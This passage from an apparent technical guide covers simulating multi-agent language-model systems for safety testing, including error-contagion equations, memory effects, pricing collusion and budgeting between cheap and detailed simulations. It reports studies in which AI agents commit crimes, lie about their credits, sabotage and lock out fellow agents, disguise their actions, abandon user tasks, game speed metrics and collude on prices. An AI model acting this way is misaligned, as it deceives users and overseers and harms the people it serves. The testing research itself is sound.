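Predictions made with the complete *f*(*m*, *k*) closely matched the runs with real language models, including how many initial sharers a post needed. Baumann and Starnini had expected this because, as in De Marzo and colleagues' tests, the agents had no memory and saw only what the measurement covered, which in this case was the post, *m* and *k*. The match is therefore little evidence about agents that remember earlier posts or read their contacts' arguments.

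However, the police post spread slightly earlier than predicted, as did the post about limiting migration, to a lesser extent. On the two random networks, the real runs for the police post were closer to the prediction from the averaged response. These mismatches are odd because the measurement and the runs used the same prompts. Sampling error may partly explain them, since 200 queries leave a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points and small errors matter most near a tipping point.

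The measurement also takes many queries, because an agent with *k* contacts can see *k* different numbers of sharers. Covering agents with up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post. One run on the network with hubs needs at most about 6,000, so the same number of queries would have been enough for more than 300 full runs. On the two random networks, no agent had more than 18 contacts, and covering all the numbers up to 18 takes about 34,000 queries. Most of the two million queries were therefore needed because of a few hubs. The measurement is worthwhile if the tester wants to examine many networks whose numbers of contacts it covers.

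### Errors that spread through working teams

A similar calculation applies to teams of agents that pass work to each other, where a false claim takes the place of the post. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the probability *s<sub>i</sub>* that agent *i* has adopted a false claim. In each round, every colleague who has adopted the claim and whose messages agent *i* reads passes it on with probability *b*. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability *c*. This gives

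$$s_i(t+1)=(1-c)\,s_i(t)+\big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_{j}\big(1-b\,s_j(t)\big)\Big],$$

where the product covers the colleagues whose messages agent *i* reads. As with the posts, the agent escapes only if every attempt to persuade it fails.

While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation is nearly linear, and the claim spreads if

$$b\lambda>c.$$

Here *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. If every agent reads *n* colleagues, *λ* equals *n*. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.3. A false claim dies out if each agent reads two colleagues, because *bλ* is 0.2, which is less than *c*. It spreads if each agent reads four, because *bλ* is then 0.4.

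Xie and colleagues compared the full equation with teams of five agents, running 20 five-round trials for each network. They used a meaningless codeword instead of a false claim and counted an agent as infected if it repeated the word exactly. The equation closely matched the observed curves, but this is a weak test because they had chosen *b* and *c* separately for each network to fit those same short curves. A codeword also makes no claim that an agent could reject. When they fitted the model to logs of real attacks, the typical error was about 17 percentage points.

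It is also risky to apply a value fitted on one network to another. The probability *b* was 0.92 in a one-way chain and 0.37 in a team where everyone read everyone. If *b* were a fixed property of the agent, the two values would be about equal. Perhaps agents pay less attention to each message when they receive more of them, which would resemble the dependence on *k* in the sharing experiment.

The shortcut criterion *bλ* > *c* fails for the chain. No agent in a one-way chain receives messages from further down, so *λ* is zero and the criterion never predicts growth. Yet the codeword had reached 92 per cent of the agents by the last round. The criterion detects errors that keep circulating and multiplying, whereas a chain can carry one error to every member in a single pass. Testers should therefore use the full equation for pipelines. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic,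 not a "calibrated risk predictor".

In another experiment, they planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six popular agent frameworks. In five of the six, every agent had adopted it by the end, even though the teams included reviewers. Where an error starts can also matter a lot. In two frameworks in which a central agent coordinates the others, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached 10 per cent of the team in one framework and 16 per cent in the other. Each run started with one mistaken agent, so a model that tracks only the average would have predicted the same outcome for both starting points.

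Whether extra links make a team more vulnerable depends on how much influence each message keeps when it goes to more recipients. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) compares two assumptions. If every link carries the same influence, more links make it easier for an error to spread. If each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its recipients, extra links do not change the threshold at which an error starts to spread. The chain and the fully connected team in *From Spark to Fire* fall between these cases. Dividing the chain's value of 0.92 among four recipients would give 0.23, but the fitted value for the fully connected team was 0.37.

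Niu and colleagues also ran a small test with six agents based on grok-4.3. A false claim persuaded 0.67 neighbours on average when each agent had two, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five, always a third of those exposed. The fraction stayed constant because of the test's design. Each agent had its own information with a stated reliability and followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability, which for two of the six agents was the false claim. The test shows that more links expose more agents, but it does not measure how easily an ordinary agent believes a mistake.

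### Memory

Two groups with the same opinions and network can still behave differently later because their members remember different things. An agent that has just rejected a change may be harder to persuade than one that has never looked at it, even if both see the same votes on the board.

Itkin measured this effect in a DeepSeek model by giving agents a controlled history of encounters and recording how far their attitudes moved at the next one. Attitudes moved 27 per cent of the way towards the opinion just met. Earlier encounters also influenced them, with 47 per cent as much weight. Suppose an agent with a neutral attitude of 0 meets an opinion of +1. Its attitude moves to about 0.40 if all its earlier encounters were also at +1, but only to about 0.14 if they were all at −1. A model that keeps only the current attitude would predict the same change in both cases.

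The usual remedy is to include the relevant memories in each agent's description, as Flint and colleagues did for the naming game. Itkin's agents were influenced mostly by their last few encounters, so a short history would be enough for them. But when Itkin removed memory from his model of AgentSociety, most of the polarisation disappeared, so a tester using that version to look for polarised groups would have missed them.

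Memory also invalidates the formula for *F*(*m*, *k*), because an agent that remembers declining a post may decide differently the next time. The tester must then measure whole sequences of exposures, or at least make *f* depend on the agent's previous answers. This extra detail does not guarantee a better forecast. Itkin (2026) points out in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* that a model can predict individual agents better without predicting the group better.

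### How small errors grow over time

The condition at the start of this section concerns one step, but a failure may take twenty. Each step of the simple model adds a new error and also changes the errors already there. If each step adds at most *ε* and multiplies earlier errors by at most *L*, the total error obeys

$$e_{t+1}\le\varepsilon+L\,e_t,$$

and after *T* steps from a correct start it is at most

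$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1},$$

or *Tε* if *L* is exactly 1. Itkin uses this standard bound to work out when a good one-step prediction is enough. For *ε* = 0.01, it gives the following limits:

| Factor per step | Largest possible error after 5 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | just under 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | about 1.9 |

The balance of votes runs from −1 to +1, so a prediction can be wrong by at most 2, and an error bound of 1.9 is practically worthless. The actual error may be much smaller because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel, but the tester can't assume they will.

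For the fifty voters, *L* follows from the response function. If all agents voted at the same time, each round would multiply a small error in the balance by the slope of the curve, *β*(1 − *m*²). With *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, the slope is about 0.5 in the stuck state (forty-seven approvals) and about 1.6 at the tipping point (thirty-six). Near the stuck state, an error of 0.01 in each round adds up to at most about 0.02, or half a vote. Near the tipping point, the same error can grow to about 0.17, or four votes, in five rounds, and chance alone moves the count by about three votes per round. The simple model can therefore predict quite accurately where a group that starts with fifty approvals will be after ten rounds, but not which way a group that starts with thirty-six will go.

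## Running the full agents: failures foreseen and failures missed

A response function contains only the reactions that a tester thought to measure. To find out whether agents do something nobody expected, the tester has to run the full agents together. The outcome then depends on choices that don't come up in simpler simulations.

### Choices that shape a detailed run

Each agent should be able to do its job alone before it is tested with others, because otherwise a bad result may only show that the agents are incompetent. Before having AI sellers compete in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of five language models a market to itself. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs, and the other four models never found it.

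Memory also affects competence. The GPT-4 sellers wrote notes for themselves after each round. When Fish and colleagues erased the notes between rounds, 6 of 12 runs reached the most profitable price, compared with 12 of 12 when the agents kept them. A tester who leaves out the memory that agents will have in deployment is therefore testing weaker agents.

The test's tools and permissions should match deployment too. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues' simulated town, the software stops agents from voting outside the town hall, but only written rules forbid arson. Agents can break the arson rule but not the voting rule, whatever model they run on. A test would miss some failures if its software blocked more actions than the real system does, and would add some if it blocked fewer.

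The run has to last long enough for slow failures to appear. The town populated by GPT-5-mini agents recorded only two crimes, but all ten agents died within seven days because they neglected the tasks that kept them alive. A tester who stopped after a day or two, or who counted only crimes, might have called the town peaceful.

Some participants in a test can be scripted. To test how agents cope with liars, Anthropic gave one real agent four scripted informants, one of which lied at a set rate. As that rate was raised, the agent's decision accuracy stayed near 85 per cent with Mythos 5 but fell to 62 per cent with the Sonnet models. Scripted informants are enough to test how one agent treats its sources, but they would not show how real agents react to being distrusted.

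The tester must also decide which model version to use, whether to mix models, and how many times to repeat each run. Emergence World shows how much depends on the number of repeats.

### How many worlds lie behind a difference

The five towns differed dramatically, as the counts in an online summary by Akkil and colleagues show:

| Model behind the ten agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
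|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

The published figures are weak evidence for ranking the models, because each row comes from one town. Akkil and colleagues ran each line-up "several times" and found the same overall behaviour each time, but they do not give the number of runs or show how much the results varied. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, an article for *Fortune*, called Claude the safest and did not mention repeated runs.

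The number of towns run with each model affects how easily chance could explain a difference between models. If the model made no difference, two Claude towns would both have less crime than two Grok towns one time in six. With three towns of each kind, all the Claude towns would have less crime one time in 20, and with five of each, one time in 252. The consistency that Akkil and colleagues describe makes luck an unlikely explanation for a contrast as large as the one between Claude and Grok. It does not support finer comparisons, and they make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

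Three of the mixed town's agents ran on Gemini, and crimes made up 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent of their actions. These agents had different roles and histories, so one agent in one town is a poor measure of its model. The town's crime total is also uncertain, because the online summary gives 352 while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

Agents reportedly behaved differently when they shared a town with other models than when they had a town of their own. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. A simple model that gave each agent the crime rate from its own town would have predicted roughly 385 crimes in the mixed town, over 50 per cent more than the 237 that occurred.

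Much less evidence supports the claim that Claude agents learned coercion from their neighbours. The two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, and one of them committed all three.

Counting crimes also missed lying. The Claude town had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none while the ledger showed that it had some. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to find these cases and then checked them against the records. The check was necessary because in the mixed town, the records confirmed only 12 of the 28 statements that the model flagged as deceptive. Some of the others were accurate reports of thefts.

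### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's August 2026 study repeated its runs far more often. In one experiment, three copies of the same model had orders to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use. It ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce that all three accepted. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or never settled.

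Some episodes that ended in a truce still had problems. In some with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this, so a shorter test would have recorded force. In several others, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest for the fastest program, and the losers abandoned the task their users had given them. One agent looked for measures of speed that seemed neutral but favoured its own programming language.

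A simpler model could have missed this failure in two ways. First, its list of actions might have been too short. If simulated agents can only edit, build and publish the program, they will overwrite each other's work forever and never lock anyone out. But the real agents had administrator rights on the shared machine. A protocol-level search that included everything an administrator can do would have found the lockout in one step, without a language model. The modeller therefore has to include every action the agents' permissions allow, even those their task doesn't call for.

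A simple model may also lack the agents' beliefs about each other's motives. No rule of the system determines whether an agent takes a conflict for an attack or for a mix-up. Once a tester knows that this matters, a crude interaction-level model can represent it by the probability *s* that an agent stands down in a given round. If a truce requires all three to do so at once, it takes on average

$$\frac{1}{s^3}$$

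rounds. That is 8 rounds if *s* is 0.5 and 1,000 rounds if *s* is 0.1. The model shows how a moderate difference between individual agents can separate quick truces from endless conflict. It exaggerates the difference, because one agent's apology makes the next more likely, and it would never have produced the contest.

### Facts that only one agent holds

In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two investments or two job candidates, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual members showed that the other was better. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model.

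A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85 per cent of episodes, but groups of other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent. Four agents voting by coin flip would do so 31 per cent of the time, so for most models discussion helped little or not at all.

The model of fifty voters would miss this, because it treats all agents as equally well informed. The tester decides who knows what and can easily add that to a simulation. It is harder to add a habit that the agents share, which Anthropic also knows from research on human groups. Members discuss what everyone already knows, and those with other facts don't mention them or don't insist once the group seems to agree.

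A short calculation shows the effect of such a habit. Suppose that each of the four agents has one fact the group needs, and that each mentions its fact with the same probability. If that probability is 75 per cent, all four facts are mentioned 32 per cent of the time; if it is 96 per cent, all four are mentioned 85 per cent of the time. A tester could measure the probability by placing one real agent in a scripted discussion where the other three agree on the wrong option. Treating the four facts as independent is optimistic, since each unmentioned fact strengthens the false consensus.

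### Identical agents, identical choices

When Anthropic started thirty copies of an agent at the same time and asked them to build a game together, eighteen created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents all betrayed each other in the same round. The overloaded job queue had a similar cause.

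Simulated agents that choose at random would almost never clash this often. If thirty agents each pick one of a hundred names, about four pairs should clash. In Anthropic's experiment, at least 153 pairs did. But a shared preference is the easiest feature to add to a simple model, because a tester can find it without running a group. An agent with a 60 per cent preference for one name will give that name about twelve times if asked twenty times. It is harder to know which choice to ask about, since a branch name hardly seems like a safety question beforehand.

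The same project produced a failure that a simple model would have predicted and that later disappeared. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, a smaller share of their proposed changes made it into the main version of the game. With 80 agents, Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes in twelve hours and completed few of them. We would expect this if agents edited files at random, because the number of pairs that can get in each other's way rises from 45 with 10 agents to 3,160 with 80.

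Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still merged most of its work. A simulation based on random edits would thus have correctly predicted failure for one generation of models but wrongly predicted it for the next.

### What the simpler models left out

| Failure | Missing ingredient | What a simpler model can show once the ingredient is known |
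|---|---|---|
| One agent locks out the others | An action outside the list | That it is possible, if the list covers every permission |
| A conflict drags on | A belief about the others' motives | Roughly how long it lasts, given the chance of standing down |
| Decisive facts go unused | A shared habit of giving way | How often the group errs, given how often a fact gets through |
| Agents all make the same choice | A shared habit of the model | How many agents clash, from repeated samples of one agent |
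| Agents change in mixed company | A mixture of models | The crime rate, if someone measured each model among the others |

Permissions are written down before any agent runs, so a simpler model can include them from the start. The other ingredients have to be measured in real agents, but a company can still use them in advance to ask questions about a new system, such as what an agent would conclude if it found its work undone.

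### Price collusion, a failure foreseen by simple models

Economists had predicted high prices between AI sellers before anyone used language models for the job. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. At prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first seller sells

$$q_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

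units, each of which costs 1 to make. If both charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing its own price, so this is the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest if both charge 1.92, where each earns about 0.34 per round. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 earns 0.41 and leaves its rival with 0.20. This temptation should push prices down.

Each seller used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the long-run profit *Q* that it expects from each price *p* in each situation *s*. Here the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. After earning profit *π* and arriving in situation *s*′, the program updates the entry:

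$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\Big]$$

The learning rate *α* was 0.15, and *δ*, the weight on future profit, was 0.95. The program usually chooses the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time. With fifteen possible prices, the whole agent is a table of 3,375 numbers.

The prices still settled well above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. The average price was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

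#### Objections to the explanation

Calvano and colleagues thought the programs had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a round, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to the old level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same response, but they also saw it after forcing a seller to *raise* its price, which no cartel would want to punish. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the sellers ended up in the same pattern of prices from every possible starting point, so they would return to high prices after any disturbance.

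The supposed punishment was also a weak deterrent. Although a one-round price cut did not increase a seller's profit in 92 per cent of pairs, a seller that played its best response to the other's fixed strategy would have earned 17.5 per cent more on average. Prices stayed high because the programs never learned this response.

Other researchers had reached similar conclusions. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes "genuine" collusion, which rests on reward and punishment, from "spurious" collusion, where programs merely fail to find a profitable price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how two identical programs without randomness always try the same prices at the same time, so neither observes what happens when it alone is cheaper. There were also practical objections, since the programs need long training and a review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic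 Collusion* (2025), reports little evidence that companies use Q-learning to set prices.

The most important result for prediction is that the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13 when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers that had not trained together and stopped all further learning. Someone who took the simulation literally would have expected sellers that had never met to compete, at least at first.

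#### Language models in the same market

Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 agents in this market for 300 rounds at a time. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but they did not know the demand formula and could not exchange messages. Their instructions did not suggest collusion. The agents quickly reached high prices without having trained together.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected prices. Both versions asked for maximum long-run profit, but one ended with a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. In 21 runs with each, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the reminder led to much higher ones, sometimes above the monopoly price. The agents that received the reminder already had the information that lower prices sell more, so stating it in the other prompt only changed how much attention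 agents paid to it. The earlier simulations could not have predicted this effect because they used Q-learning programs, which have no prompt.

To learn why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and resumed the runs from there. The agent then set a higher price than it had originally. This is good evidence that worry about price wars raises prices. It may not be the main cause of the high prices, though, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

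Economic theory predicts that sellers find collusion less attractive when they care less about the future, but this prediction failed. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that instruction. The instruction may be a poor substitute for a lower discount factor *δ*. Indeed, agents that received it wrote about price wars more often.

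In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the reminder about profitability. The average price was 1.79, or about 0.70 on the scale from competition to monopoly. That is close to the Q-learning programs' 0.67, but the agreement is partly luck, since GPT-4 with the other prompt was at about 0.48. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The reminder again led to higher prices, but with the other prompt the average price was below the competitive level.

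Simple economics better predicted what would bring prices down. In 2005, the economist Joseph Harrington calculated that a cartel lowers its prices if expected damages grow with the overcharge. When Garra deducted such damages from the agents' profits, prices under the prompt with the reminder fell close to the competitive level. A warning in the prompt lowered them less. Huang and colleagues also found that warnings were often not enough while collusion remained profitable.

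#### Messages, matched prices and divided markets

Anthropic's pricing game had between three and eight sellers with the same costs. With a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with the same costs and product would also charge the same price under perfect competition. The gap between price and cost would be better evidence, but Anthropic does not report it.

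Sellers can also collude by dividing the market between them, which is not possible in a market where each seller has only one product. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that sold several products did this.

The Q-learning simulations therefore correctly predicted that independent sellers could arrive at high prices without being told to collude. They were wrong about sellers that had never traded with each other, and they made no predictions about prompts. Punishment, their explanation for the high prices, is doubtful for the Q-learning programs themselves, although something like it may apply to language models that write about price wars. The experiments with language models also leave a gap, because two copies of GPT-4 that have never traded with each other still share the same training. They are therefore less like strangers than two sellers that use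 different models.

### A market where the first offer wins

Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in 2025, produced a failure that standard market models gave little reason to expect. Agents acting for businesses make offers to agents looking for services on behalf of customers. All the language models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

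Economists have models of buyers who stop looking early because searching takes time. But a modeller would have been unlikely to assume that time limits the search of agents that can read several offers in seconds. The abstract simulation again leaves out a tendency that the language models share, which a tester can measure by showing one agent the same offers in every possible order.

With that measurement, a very simple model can show the consequences. Suppose an agent accepts the first of three offers 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. A business that makes the best offer but takes a little longer to prepare it wins only one sale in twenty, so businesses will compete on speed and neglect quality. The platform could hold back all offers until a deadline and show them in random order. That would stop businesses competing on speed, but the best offer would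 still win only a third of the time, because the agent still wouldn't compare them.

### When the extra detail changes nothing

Full agents sometimes produce the same group result as a much simpler model. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Schelling model, in which members of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences can produce strong segregation. The grid had 400 cells, about 320 of them occupied, and an agent was happy if at least 70 per cent of its neighbours belonged to its own group.

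In the second version, a language model counted the neighbours for one of the agents. The share of happy agents rose from about 65 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in both versions, and statistical tests found no difference. Twenty runs took 2 seconds with the ordinary model and 8,917 seconds with the language model.

This is very weak evidence that detail is unnecessary. One agent is 0.3 per cent of the population, so even if its mistakes had also made all eight of its neighbours unhappy, the share of happy agents would have changed by less than 3 percentage points. The confidence intervals could be up to 10 points wide. The language model also had little opportunity to do anything unusual, because it could only add to two counters and had already passed a test of that task, and the two versions were the same model as long as it counted correctly.

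In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with LLM agents in place of all the players. Players on a network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. A player earned 7 points from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for betraying a neighbour who cooperated, and nothing otherwise.

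Groups of Llama 4 agents followed the human pattern, with cooperation falling at first and then levelling off. As with the people, it made little difference whether the players were on a regular grid or on a network where some had many more neighbours:

| | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation, grid | 37% | 29% |
| Average cooperation, uneven network | 41% | 31% |
| Spread between players, grid (standard deviation) | 17 points | 7 points |
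| Spread between players, uneven network | 16 points | 15 points |

Individual agents resembled people less closely than the group averages did. On the grid, the agents differed from each other much less than people did, and after betraying their neighbours, they reacted to the neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction to people. So a group can show roughly the right average even if the rule for its members is wrong. That is encouraging for forecasting the average under the same conditions, but it doesn't help predict what happens when the rewards change, because that depends on how individuals react.

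The match in the average is also less impressive because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine language models, which cooperated at very different rates, and chose Llama 4 as the closest to the people. On the uneven network, simulated players who flipped a coin reproduced the variation between people better than the Llama 4 agents did, although the coin was weighted using the human average.

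A convincing test of whether detail matters would replace all the agents with language-model agents, let them do more than count, and measure the outcome precisely enough to detect a difference someone would care about. In the Schelling model, each call to the language model took about 7 seconds, so twenty runs with 320 language-model agents would have taken about a month on the same machine if the calls ran one after another.

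## Dividing a budget between cheap and expensive simulations

Suppose the voting company has $4,100 for tests. A detailed run, in which fifty real agents vote for ten rounds on one change, costs $40, and a run of the interaction-level simulation costs one cent. The company could buy 102 detailed runs, 410,000 cheap ones or a mixture. The best mixture depends on whether the company wants to estimate how often a known failure happens or to find unknown failures.

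To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs detailed runs on a random sample of ordinary changes, and most of those runs will end without a failure. A search that concentrates on suspicious changes finds more failures per dollar, but the share of its runs that fail is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

### Correcting a few detailed runs with many cheap ones

Rex and Qian (2026), in *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators*, point out that replacing the detailed simulation with the abstract one reduces the variance of an estimate but introduces bias. Running the abstract simulation more times only gives a more precise measurement of its own failure rate.

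A method called control variates avoids the bias by using the cheap model only to correct for an unlucky sample. The tester runs both simulations on the same *n* random scenarios and the cheap one on many more, *m* in total. Let *Y* be 1 if the detailed run fails and 0 otherwise, and let *X* be the same for the cheap run. The estimate of the failure rate is

$$\bar Y_n+\alpha\,(\bar X_m-\bar X_n),$$

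where a bar means an average over that number of scenarios.

For example, suppose 8 of 100 detailed runs fail. The abstract model flags those 8 scenarios and 4 others, or 12 per cent of the sample, but only 10 per cent of all 10,000 scenarios. The sample apparently contained a larger share of dangerous scenarios than the full set, so 8 per cent is probably too high. With *α* = 2/3, the corrected estimate is 8 + (2/3)(10 − 12), or about 6.7 per cent.

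The term in brackets is zero on average, however wrong the cheap model is, so it adds no bias. To see how much it helps, let *σ* and *τ* be the standard deviations of *Y* and *X*, and *ρ* their correlation. The variance of the first average is *σ*²/*n*. Because the *n* scenarios are among the *m*, the bracket has variance *τ*²(1/*n* − 1/*m*) and covariance −*ρστ*(1/*n* − 1/*m*) with the first average. The variance of the whole estimate is therefore

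$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\left(\frac1n-\frac1m\right)\left(\alpha^2\tau^2-2\alpha\rho\sigma\tau\right).$$

This is smallest when *α* = *ρσ*/*τ*, which gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac nm\right)\right].$$

With 100 detailed runs and 10,000 cheap ones, the company spends $4,100. What it gets for the money depends on the correlation:

| Correlation *ρ* | Detailed runs needed for the same precision without the cheap model | Their cost |
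|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 505 | about $20,200 |
| 0.44 | 123 | about $4,900 |
| 0.3 | 110 | about $4,400 |

A correlation of 0.9 is hard to reach when the only verdicts are "fail" and "pass". If 20 per cent of scenarios fail in each simulation, the cheap model must miss no more than 8 per cent of the failures and raise false alarms in no more than 2 per cent of the harmless scenarios. The middle row of the table shows the abstract model scored earlier, which has a miss rate of 30 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. That model was useful for finding failures, but for estimation it is worth only 23 extra runs. If failures occur in 2 per cent of scenarios and the error rates stay the same, the correlation drops to 0.17 and the model is worth three extra runs.

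The correlation has to be between the verdicts, as Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) stress in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*. If a cheap model always predicts ten approvals too many, its predictions correlate perfectly with the real count, but its verdict is wrong whenever the real count is between 16 and 25. In this case the tester can correct the error by raising the cheap model's threshold from 26 approvals to 36.

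Randomness in the agents limits the correlation further. Suppose half of all changes are never wrongly accepted, and the other half are wrongly accepted in 40 per cent of runs. Even an abstract model that always identifies the risky half reaches a correlation of only 0.5, because it can't predict the chance events in a particular detailed run. Engineers who simulate bridges or aircraft often have less of this problem, since many of their simulators give the same result for the same input.

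Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization*, give the best ratio of cheap to detailed runs. If a detailed run costs *c*<sub>d</sub> and a cheap one *c*<sub>c</sub>, it is

$$\frac mn=\sqrt{\frac{c_d}{c_c}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

At the company's prices, this is about 131 cheap runs per detailed run for *ρ* = 0.9 and about 20 for *ρ* = 0.3. The exact ratio hardly matters when cheap runs cost a cent. Even if they were free and unlimited, 100 detailed runs would be worth only 526 at *ρ* = 0.9, so the company would gain more from improving the cheap model than from running it more often.

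The method can also waste money if the cheap simulation isn't cheap enough. According to the same survey, it beats detailed runs alone only if

$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\sqrt{\frac{c_c}{c_d}}<1.$$

At *ρ* = 0.9, a simulation passes this test if it costs 25% as much as the detailed one, but fails if it costs about 56% as much.

In practice the tester has to estimate *ρ* and *α* from the paired runs, and eight failures are too few to estimate either reliably. Using the same runs to choose *α* and to estimate the failure rate also brings back a little bias, which the tester could avoid by choosing *α* from a small, separate pilot.

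### Estimating rare failures

If a failure is rare, a random sample of detailed runs may not contain it. The tester can then use the abstract model to choose which cases to simulate in detail, and weight the results to correct for that selection. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

In a simple version, the cheap model flags 10 per cent of scenarios. The tester spends 100 detailed runs on flagged scenarios, of which 12 fail, and 100 on unflagged ones, of which 1 fails. The estimated failure rate is

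$$0.1\times0.12+0.9\times0.01=0.021,$$

or 2.1 per cent. The single unflagged failure accounts for almost half of this, because unflagged scenarios are nine times as common. It is also the shakiest part of the estimate, since one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 5 per cent among the unflagged scenarios.

A tester who ran only flagged scenarios would have reported 1.2 per cent. Chaudhuri and Willcox therefore require every scenario that can occur to have some chance of being selected. If this holds, an inaccurate low-compute model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

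### Learning the gap between two simulators

Control variates correct an average. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, developed a method that instead predicts what the expensive simulator would produce under conditions where nobody has run it. They demonstrated it on two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. In its basic form, the method assumes that

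$$\text{expensive}(x)=r\times\text{cheap}(x)+\delta(x),$$

where *x* stands for the conditions, *r* is a constant and *δ* is a gap that can vary with the conditions.

Suppose the interaction-level simulation predicts final approval of 20, 50 and 80 per cent for three group sizes, and the detailed simulation gives 28, 52 and 76 per cent. These results fit *r* = 0.8 and a constant gap of 12 points. If the interaction-level simulation predicts 60 per cent for a fourth size, the method predicts that the detailed simulation will also give 60 per cent (0.8 × 60 + 12).

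Real gaps are rarely constant, so Kennedy and O'Hagan describe the gap with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar conditions have similar gaps. It gives each prediction a margin of error that grows with distance from the conditions already tested. The tester can use these margins to choose the next run. In the methods Chaudhuri and Willcox review, a program picks the conditions and simulator expected to give the most information per dollar. To estimate a failure rate, it concentrates on conditions near the boundary between safe and failing, since the outcome is already clear elsewhere.

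This works best when conditions are numbers, such as a group's size or polling rate, because the similarity of two code changes is much harder to judge. The assumption that similar conditions have similar gaps is also less reliable near a tipping point. The voting group tends towards rejection with thirty-four approvals on the board and towards approval with thirty-eight. If the cheap simulation puts the tipping point at forty instead of thirty-six, the gap between the two simulations is large between those values and close to zero elsewhere, so a few evenly spaced runs could miss it.

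### Searching with two driving simulators

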